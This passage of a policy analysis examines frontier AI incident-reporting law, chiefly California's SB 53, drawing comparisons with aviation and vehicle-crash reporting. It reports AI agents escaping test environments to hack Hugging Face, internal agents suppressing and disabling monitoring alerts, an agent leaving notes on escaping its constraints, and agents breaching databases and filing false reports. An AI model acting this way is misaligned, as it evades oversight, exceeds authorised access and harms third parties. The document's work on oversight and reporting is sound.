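Even this reporting system misses crashes. Many cars with driver assistance record little data, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that a manufacturer may never learn that driver assistance was on unless the owner says so. After NHTSA amended the order in 2025, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* said the changes did not meaningfully address under-reporting. Frontier developers should have less trouble learning when their models were involved in an incident, at least for models that run on their own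 computers.

### Paid tips and stolen data

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has staff review tips about any violation of securities law and pays for some of them. Under a 2010 law, a person whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. According to its annual reports, the SEC received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 fiscal year and about 25,000 in 2024, by which time it had awarded more than $2 billion. But two people sent more than half of the 2024 tips, so growth in the total is a poor measure of how many useful warnings the SEC receives.

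SB 53 offers employees no reward, and copying the SEC's formula wouldn't change much. The SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the maximum penalty under SB 53. Even if California dropped that threshold, the SEC's top rate of 30 percent would yield at most $300,000, and a safety researcher at a leading company may stand to lose far more than that in shares. The reward might appeal more to contractors, but SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation.

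State laws on data breaches offer some of the best evidence that mandatory reporting can change what companies do. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting. Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft, but they show more about the laws' effects than the number of reports filed would.

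The same study shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. SB 53 covers a model's deception only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition that leaves companies much more room for interpretation than the encryption exemption did.

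### What would carry over to AI

The aviation and vehicle reporting systems work for different reasons. Pilots report because doing so can spare them a penalty. Carmakers report because the law requires it and because other people usually see a crash. A frontier developer that catches its model deceiving it gets no protection from penalties for reporting, and no one outside the company sees it happen.

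In both systems, people with the right expertise also read the reports and can ask for more information. NASA's analysts call the pilot, and NHTSA can order a company to answer questions. Cal OES has an expert but can't make a company reply.

Companies have exploited definitions that depend on judgement. When NHTSA's rules on safety defects were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problem NHTSA had identified.

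Too many reports can be as unhelpful as too few. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions because those reports rarely gave it anything to act on. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. This fragmentation makes it hard to combine the data and learn from it. AI companies could face similarly fragmented requirements if many states passed slightly different laws, even though each state would receive few reports.

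Other features of aviation are harder to copy in AI, which has only a handful of developers. Removing names from reports protects a pilot, who is one of many thousands, but officials could often guess which of six AI companies had written a report. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions, while some of the FAA's other reporting programmes depend on unions as partners. They also worry that a relationship as close as the FAA's with airlines would let AI companies capture their regulator.

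The number of reports also matters. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control. At NASA's rate of one alert for every 280 reports, those would probably have produced no alert. But a single report about AI can be more useful than this comparison suggests, because it can reveal a weakness that several developers share, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion did for Anthropic. A state with few reports should therefore investigate each one closely, as crash investigators do, instead of waiting for a pattern to appear.

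### The argument over near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults, so an office that receives reports of them can learn about those faults without waiting for a disaster. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. According to NHTSA, during its investigation of Cruise's cars the company identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which 5 were collisions.

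Before both the TWA crash and the Hugging Face intrusion, one company held information that might have helped others. Another airline had a near miss about six weeks before the crash, and unauthorised messages were first seen at OpenAI about six and a half weeks before the attack. Unlike OpenAI, the airline understood what had nearly happened.

That difference is also the best argument against requiring AI companies to report near misses. A plane that clears a mountain by a few hundred feet has clearly nearly crashed, but it is much harder to say what disaster an AI agent has nearly caused when it leaves a message for another agent. If companies had to report every event that might have led to serious harm, they would face the same uncertain judgements that weaken SB 53's deception category.

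The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, argued in May 2026 that voluntary channels are generally better than formal reporting for sharing and analysing near misses. Its members already have an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use this agreement. Nothing public shows that OpenAI used it to warn anyone about the messages in May. A channel that only members can see may work well, but legislators can't rely on it without evidence that it does.

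NHTSA, which has no obvious reason to favour AI developers, also declined in 2026 to require reports of near misses, because of the burden on companies. That reasoning doesn't apply well to SB 53. NHTSA receives thousands of reports of real crashes and can demand near-miss data in an investigation, so it loses little by not collecting it routinely. Cal OES may have received no incident reports, and it can't demand more data.

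A workable reporting duty could follow NHTSA's method and define a near miss by an observable fact. For example, the law could require developers to report whenever a model reaches a computer or network outside the environment set for it. Staff could usually establish this from logs, without judging how close the incident came to catastrophe. The rule would have covered the internet access that OpenAI staff saw in May and again on 8 July. It would miss a model that conceals its actions without leaving its environment, so the deception category would still be necessary.

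The cost of reporting depends on the number of reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post about the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require some reports even when no harm occurred, raises the concern that reporting every escape would be expensive. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes a company about two hours. Suppose six developers each filed 50 near misses a year and spent 20 hours on each, ten times as long. That would take 6,000 hours a year, or three or four full-time employees across the industry. Officials might need about as many staff to read the reports properly. Companies with billions in revenue can afford this reporting. Monitoring every test well enough to notice an escape would cost much more, but developers arguably should be doing that anyway.

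A weekly or monthly list would reduce the burden further. Companies could immediately report escapes that reached someone else's systems and list the rest later, just as carmakers report serious crashes within days and many lesser ones monthly.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that existing rules don't reliably ensure that companies report serious AI failures or learn from them. GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, published the paper on 18 September 2026. Older reporting systems support some of the paper's recommendations much better than others.

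| Recommendation | Support from older systems | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Strong | Defining them by facts and not by forecasts |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Moderate | Avoiding reports of failures that a test safely contained |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Strong | Finding experts who don't depend on developers |
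| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Thin | Identifying agents that have escaped or been altered |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Strong | Storing and protecting sensitive logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Strong for individuals, weaker for companies | Preserving the threat of a penalty |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Strong | Paying staff to follow up |

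Extending incident reporting to training and internal use would change more in Europe than in California or New York, whose laws already apply to models that companies haven't released. NHTSA's order offers a sensible limit, since it covers prototypes only when they crash on roads open to the public. It leaves out crashes on private tracks, which are part of testing and don't endanger the public. The same reasoning would exempt a model that misbehaves inside a sealed environment but cover one that gets out.

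Aviation is a good argument for independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the TWA crash and uncovered the earlier near miss, doesn't regulate airlines and can't fine them. Companies have less reason to fear it, so they cooperate, partly to learn what it finds. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also recommends an independent agency for AI incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting.

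A state probably couldn't justify a permanent board for a few cases a year. It could instead keep a list of qualified outside investigators, charge the developer for their work and let state officials decide what the investigators examine. OpenAI itself set the limits of the METR and Redwood Research study, so taking that decision away from the developer would be an improvement. The hardest part would be finding people who know enough to investigate a leading developer but don't hope to work for it.

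Hugging Face didn't know at first who had attacked it, and a way to tell whose agent was responsible would have helped. NHTSA's crash reports include each vehicle's identification number, which a car can't easily lose while driving. But an agent that has escaped its developer's control may not carry a label, and someone running a stolen model could remove one. Better attribution is worth researching, but older systems give little evidence that a state could simply require it.

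Rules on keeping data have stronger support and probably cost less. NHTSA says companies can generally report crashes of fully automated vehicles in great detail because those vehicles record so much. But according to research cited by Wei and Heim, companies that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records. A reporting duty without a duty to keep logs could therefore leave investigators with less evidence than before. Developers would need to protect the logs, which may contain customers' data or details of how an attack worked.

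Safe harbours are the hardest of the seven. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already proposed protecting developers from some liability, because they hesitate to disclose anything that could be used against them. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they cooperate. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. OpenAI published a long account of its failures in August 2026 and faced a state lawsuit by November, so other developers may now see candour as risky.

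But the aviation waiver protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and it excludes accidents and crimes. A company that ran dangerous tests without adequate monitoring shouldn't escape responsibility by filing a report. Immunity from a $1 million penalty also wouldn't persuade many large developers to report, because they have more to fear from private lawsuits. Protecting them from those lawsuits would be a much bigger concession, and it would leave the victims of an intrusion to cover their own losses.

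A narrower version would better fit the record of older reporting systems. The state could promise not to seek penalties over a near miss that a company reported on time, and could keep the report itself out of court. Investigators and victims could still get the underlying logs, and hiding an incident would still be illegal. California could pilot this for a few years and compare the number and quality of reports, though it might be unable to keep the reports out of federal court.

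The Cruise settlement is a ready model for GovAI's final recommendation. NHTSA gave the company 60 days to submit a plan for better reporting, could ask for changes, and required regular meetings to check progress. NHTSA imposed these terms only after catching a violation, whereas GovAI would make plans to fix failures a normal consequence of an incident. Aviation also shares lessons across the industry, which the Cruise order did not do. NASA publishes short lessons from other people's mistakes in a newsletter that is read more than 1.5 million times a year. An AI version would have far fewer readers and would have to omit details that could help attackers, but a one-page warning to every frontier developer would cost almost nothing to send.

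## What California did after the summer of 2026

Between August and November 2026, California officials investigated and sued OpenAI, set up two schemes for outside experts to check AI systems, and proposed much stricter rules for developers. But by early December they had not widened SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Another company whose agents broke into someone's servers that month would have had the same grounds as OpenAI for not telling the state.

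Only one row of this table contains new legislation.

| Date (2026) | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | None |
| August and September | The attorney general investigates OpenAI and issues subpoenas | Binding on OpenAI |
| September | Governor Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted law, with the main work due in 2027 |
| 18 September | Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26 | Binding on state agencies, not on companies |
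| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI | None unless a court rules for the state or OpenAI settles |
| 18 November | Newsom releases *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | None, because it only makes recommendations |

### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

OpenAI asked for two additions to SB 53 eleven days after Cal OES told legislators that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the law's threshold. Its global affairs team made the request in a LinkedIn post, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The first addition would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. The second would hold developers to stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

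A year earlier OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, warning Newsom that young companies, unlike large firms, often couldn't absorb the costs of compliance. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, now made much the same point about OpenAI's own proposal. OpenAI says its new safeguards took a lot of engineering work and delayed its research, so a legal requirement would impose a burden on rivals that OpenAI already bears. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. His worry about small companies would matter little if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers.

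The bigger gap in the requests is that neither addition would require a company to tell the state what it learns from monitoring its models. Even if monitoring had caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face, Cal OES would have been entitled to a report only if the incident met the existing definition.

SB 53 made OpenAI's request easier, because OpenAI could propose two additions to an existing law instead of a new law. No report filed under SB 53 visibly contributed to the request.

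### The attorney general relies on older laws

In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring and signed a binding agreement with the company. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that omits SB 53, the state law written specifically for these companies.

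The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites two laws, the state's unfair competition law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance. The complaint's introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor the 2025 agreement.

Bonta makes two main claims in the case. He says OpenAI deceived the public by promising that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He also says the tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, which makes them a public nuisance. Governments have used this old doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids. Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", a phrase Huo (2026) also quotes in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

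SB 53 could still enter the case through the unfair competition law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices and which plaintiffs often use to enforce other statutes. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits such a failure if the policies are part of a large developer's published safety plan. But in the introduction, Bonta uses the alleged failure to argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, not that it broke SB 53.

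He had good reasons to prefer the older laws. Under SB 53 he could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let him ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as he is now doing (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A Cal OES official had also told legislators that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion, which would have made it hard for him to argue otherwise.

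The facts in the complaint seem to come from OpenAI's publications, the press and the investigation, which produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. The evidence also includes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. According to Boone, Bonta also cites a research report OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

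The episode in the October disclosure may be the year's most likely candidate for a mandatory report. The agents were in real use, so OpenAI could not easily invoke the deception category's exception for evaluations. OpenAI would have had to report if the agents actually suppressed an alert, if doing so counts as deception, and if the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. None of these conditions is certain, though a loss of monitoring makes the last one easier to meet than it was for the Hugging Face intrusion. No public record shows whether OpenAI reported the episode.

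Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details of other incidents. If SB 53 had required a report of every loss of control, he could have asked Cal OES for a list of incidents in August instead of arguing with OpenAI about them in November.

Even how OpenAI discovered the attack remains unclear. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In its published account, OpenAI instead attributes the discovery to an alert on its own network. A report filed in July might have committed the company to one version, if the form had required it to state how it found out.

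In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with his office.

Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, so their lawsuit isn't open to the same criticism about singling out one company. The groups sued under the Unfair Competition Law because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It cites news organisations for these incidents,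 including the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News.

### States without such a law moved as fast

Officials elsewhere also relied on what newspapers and companies had published. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press accounts of an agent leaving notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The coalition said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

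Alabama, which has no equivalent of SB 53, went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena demanding answers about OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own about five weeks later.

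This comparison counts against the idea that SB 53 enabled California's investigation. A state with no incident reports, portal or AI adviser could still demand documents from OpenAI within about five weeks of the company's admission. California did go to court, and Bonta's complaint contains a number that OpenAI had not published, but he obtained it by investigating.

### Two laws on outside checks

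In early September, Newsom signed two laws that could help the state check companies' claims. SB 813, by Senator McNerney, sets up a process for certifying "independent verification organisations", outside bodies with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

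SB 53 needs outside checks of this kind, but the new laws mostly prepare organisations to do the checking. Soon after signing them, Newsom asked officials whether the state should require large developers to bring verification organisations into their labs, which suggests that SB 813 does not already require this.

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to post the criteria and procedures for organisations that want to be certified, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first task under AB 1405. No organisation is therefore likely to be certified before the middle of 2027.

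Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, with Senator Wiener as a co-author, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025). That was seven months before Newsom signed SB 53 and seventeen months before the intrusion. The bill did not come out of SB 53 or begin as a response to the summer's incidents. The incidents may have made both bills easier to sign, since Newsom's order mentions them as background.

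Legislators had twice tried to require outside audits before this. SB 1047 would have required them yearly from January 2026, and a mid-2025 draft of SB 53 required them to check whether developers were following their own safety plans. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called AI auditing a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow, so the SB 1047 date may have been too ambitious. But the industry would probably have grown faster with guaranteed customers. California dropped the requirement from SB 53 and is now training and certifying auditors, but it has not decided whether anyone must hire them.

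### The executive order of 18 September

Newsom's order asked the Government Operations Agency to assess at least four changes to state law and report to him by 16 November. The order drew heavily on SB 53 and the bill he had vetoed.

| Proposed change | What SB 53 supplied | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification organisations work inside large developers' labs and audit them periodically | The category of large frontier developer | Yearly outside audits in SB 1047 |
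| Outsiders verify safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments | The duty to produce these documents | Audits in the mid-2025 draft of SB 53 |
| Frontier models have a "kill switch", which outsiders keep testing | Only the definition of a frontier model | The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 |
| Companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" | The reporting duty and the definition to amend | The broader definition in SB 1047 |

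The fourth change bears most directly on early warning. Newsom asked for a definition that would cover the incidents large developers had recently disclosed, effectively admitting that the existing one might not. Cal OES, which is part of his office, had defended the existing threshold less than six weeks earlier.

The reasons Newsom gave in the order came from the news. He cited "revelations" about agents hacking other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and about people apparently trying to create bioweapons with AI products. He didn't mention any incident report or summary of internal risks that Cal OES had received, though confidentiality may explain that.

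Public alarm was also high that month. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) describes the panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Several industry leaders had just endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for slower development, and Newsom had raised the idea of a special legislative session. Under that much pressure, Newsom would probably have done something even without SB 53.

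SB 53 had limited influence on the choice of agency. The law assigns the Government Operations Agency to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. That plan is due on 1 January 2027 and does not concern incidents. But the agency had to consult Cal OES, which by then had run the reporting system for more than eight months and had learned how little the definition covered.

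The proposal to widen reporting attracted the least attention of the four. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) gave the most prominence to oversight and the kill switch. A kill switch is easier to explain to voters than an amended definition, but it is of little use to officials who don't know that they need it.

### What the November report recommends

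The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, covered much more than the four questions. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Newsom released the recommendations in Washington two days after Bonta sued OpenAI.

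The report recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's summary. The summary doesn't give a new definition of a reportable incident, and the effect of the change would depend on that wording. If legislators only dropped the requirement that a "loss of control" hurt someone, they would still have to decide what the phrase means. Some of the 80 cases at OpenAI may have been close to disaster and others trivial.

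A wide definition could also bring Cal OES more reports than its staff can read. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups cite news reports that companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. If just a thousand of those had to be reported in a year, and each took an official one working day, the office would need four or five full-time staff to read them. Five salaries are a tiny expense for California, so this is a weak objection to a wider duty, but legislators would need to fund them.

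Companies would have to develop procedures for containing and shutting down their own models, and outsiders would verify that the procedures worked. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53 does not give the state this power. Its mid-2025 draft came closest, but the Assembly committee noted that the draft would only have required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, not to maintain that ability.

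The July intrusion shows that such a power would depend on companies reporting problems early. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to link it to its own models. During that week, the governor could have had a working kill switch without knowing which company's models to turn off. He could have used it in time only if OpenAI had told the state about earlier problems, such as the agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later, and a state official with the power to object might have made it wait.

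A shutdown order also can't stop a stolen copy of a model running on a thief's computers. The proposal therefore makes it more important to report thefts of model weights promptly, but SB 53 requires those reports only after someone has been hurt. *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, had argued in general terms in October that a switch would not be enough.

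The report proposes a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. It also calls for transparency about how far companies have automated their AI research. Newsom's order didn't list this subject, and the proposals go further than anything in SB 1047, which he vetoed.

The cap would be difficult to enforce. If the rule applied only where humans had no input, a company could keep one engineer to approve each step and claim to be exempt. Officials would also need to know what happens inside a company long before it releases anything. The closest information SB 53 provides them is the quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies could expand those summaries to describe how much research their models do unaided, but the law does not currently require it.

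The report calls for the state to set minimum standards itself and to require independent testing throughout training, development and use, which would change SB 53's basic approach. At present, a large developer describes in its own safety plan how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, according to the California Legislature's text. Bonta would find it far easier to show that a company had broken a state standard than an ambiguous promise of its own, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

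The standards would apply to all AI developers, not just the handful that SB 53 covers. This makes Kimura's worry about small companies much more serious than it was for OpenAI's request. A start-up with ten employees could not pay for outside testing at every stage of a model's development, so legislators would need to scale the requirements to each model's danger or exempt most companies from the expensive ones.

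### A framework to extend, or a delay?

Supporters of SB 53 can point to how quickly California responded. Newsom signed his order 59 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, and had detailed recommendations two months later. By contrast, a year passed between his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. Officials in 2026 could concentrate on what was missing because they didn't have to argue again about which companies to cover, what a safety plan was or where reports should go.

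SB 53 was useful even though it failed. Because the law set a threshold, legislators could ask an official in August whether the intrusion had met it, and the answer gave them something specific to fix. Without the law, they would have started with only a general sense that someone should have told the state.

Critics can reply that the information that started this process came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, reporters and outside researchers, and none of it came through SB 53. The prosecutors used consumer protection and nuisance law, and Alabama acted without a frontier AI law. Newsom also didn't need a statute to bring in experts, since he had done so in 2024, when California had no such law.

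As far as the public record shows, the critics are right about the investigations and the lawsuit. SB 53's supporters have the better case on the proposals for incident reporting and for verifying companies' documents, which would build directly on the law. The proposed shutdown power and cap on self-improvement take little from the law beyond some definitions.

The critics also charge that SB 53, a weak law, postponed a stronger one. But Newsom's veto of SB 1047 caused the delay, a year before SB 53 became law. Without the veto, California could have had a shutdown requirement, outside audits and a broader reporting duty by the summer of 2026. Instead, Newsom issued an order similar to SB 1047 that summer, asking whether those measures were feasible.

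Legislators probably had no realistic chance of passing a stronger law in 2025, so SB 53 itself probably didn't cause the delay. They had to weaken even SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, and Newsom had already shown that he would veto a bill he thought went too far. SB 53 also didn't persuade legislators that the job was finished, since they went on to pass SB 813 and AB 1405. Without SB 53, California would most likely have had no such law, and Newsom would have had no reporting duty to widen.

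The claim about speed is also incomplete, because the recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But he will have to get it past companies that helped to narrow SB 53. OpenAI's August request suggests that some of these companies may now resist less, at least on monitoring.

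California's laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to pass them as urgency measures. If legislators widen the definition in 2027 without that majority, developers won't have to comply with the change until January 2028, almost eighteen months after the attack on Hugging Face.

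## Copies in other states and the risk of federal override

Illinois copied the narrow definition of a reportable incident before California officials proposed a wider one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face five days after the signing, so Illinois legislators could not have considered the intrusion when they passed the bill.

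### What Illinois copied and what it changed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and the RAISE Act and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It differs in the provisions surrounding the definition of an incident.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
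| Who receives reports | Cal OES | DFS office | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, with a right to sue | No | Yes, but with no right to sue under the act |
| First yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

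Illinois sends each report directly to the attorney general, who can sue over it and won't have to wait for another agency to forward it.

The audit is the biggest addition. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the findings and send it to both offices. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety plans, transparency and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't directly check whether the company reported what it should have. But the safety plan must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the job, so an auditor could easily find an incident that hadn't been reported to any state.

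Illinois's whistleblower rules mostly match California's. The anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors are all in SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting among Illinois's distinctive features. Unlike California's whistleblower chapter, Illinois's rules protect employees who go to the agency that receives companies' reports. Neither state's rules cover contractors.

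Illinois's remedies are weaker than California's. The Illinois act bans retaliation but sets no civil penalty for it and creates no private right to sue. A safety researcher fired for warning the state would have to rely on Illinois's older Whistleblower Act, without the rules of proof that SB 53 gives a researcher in California.

### One definition, one gap

Pritzker presented the law as part of a national framework that states were leading because Congress had been unwilling to act, according to Capitol News Illinois. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect already created such a framework.

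Companies gain because their lawyers can decide once whether an event qualifies. Officials also gain, because a company that has told New York and Illinois within three days has little reason to wait fifteen days to tell California. If a report reaches one state but not another, that is a good sign that somebody broke the law, but officials will notice only if the state offices compare the reports they receive. New York's office can share reports with any government, while Illinois copied California's shorter list of recipients.

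The drawback is that the same incidents can go unreported to all three offices. As Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July, the three definitions are identical, so their doubts about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion apply to all three laws. If a developer's agents break into another company in 2027, hurt nobody and hide nothing, none of the three states will be entitled to a report. If New York had kept its original, broader definition, officials could at least have compared a broad reporting duty with a narrow one.

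Fixing the definition everywhere it is used now requires three legislatures to amend their laws. If California acts alone, its officials will hear about more incidents, but the states' definitions will no longer match, which gives companies a better argument for a single federal rule. Acting alone still seems worthwhile, because a shared definition is much less useful when it excludes the events officials most need to hear about. CSIS, the Washington think tank that compared state and international rules, found similar bills at earlier stages in Michigan and Massachusetts, so the wording may soon matter in more states.

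### How a state could give up its reports voluntarily

All three laws let companies follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. Under the California text published by Counsel Stack, this would work as follows:

1. The federal government issues a law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents. Its standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
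2. Cal OES designates that document by regulation. It may do this but doesn't have to.
3. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard.
4. As far as the developer meets that standard, it counts as complying with California's reporting section.
5. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates California law.
6. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions in the first step, Cal OES must withdraw the regulation.

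Under the fifth step, a company that opted into federal guidance would be bound by it under state law until the company withdrew its declaration, even though such guidance is normally only advice.

Suppose a developer that has opted in loses control of a model in 2029 and someone is injured. The developer would report the incident only to the federal government, and Cal OES would learn of it only if a federal official passed the report on or the incident became news. California's attorney general could still sue over a missing federal report, but would first have to learn that it was missing. The state would still receive internal-use summaries, which a different section requires, as well as warnings from employees and reports from the public.

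New York avoids most of this problem because it requires a copy of the federal report.

Illinois's clause is harder to trigger because the federal rule must also require independent audits comparable to the state's own. If a federal rule qualifies, the Illinois agency has to designate it, and a company that meets it counts as complying with the whole act, not just the reporting section. Illinois could therefore lose the internal-use summaries too.

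### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since 2025, and CSIS describes three steps it has taken. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan recommended restricting AI-related funding for states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined wider limits on federal funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

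None of these steps can repeal SB 53, because an executive order doesn't override a state statute. The task force would have to win in court, and SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. The funding threat is more serious, since Cal OES is partly federally funded. But the Action Plan referred to programmes related to AI, and cutting off disaster relief over a reporting law would be far more drastic.

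Congress is the more serious threat because it can displace state laws outright. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

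The draft was weaker than state law in only some respects. Its definition of a reportable event didn't require actual harm, but it left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI considered it the best federal proposal so far, but harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly.

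Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In a statement from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different sets of state rules. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace.

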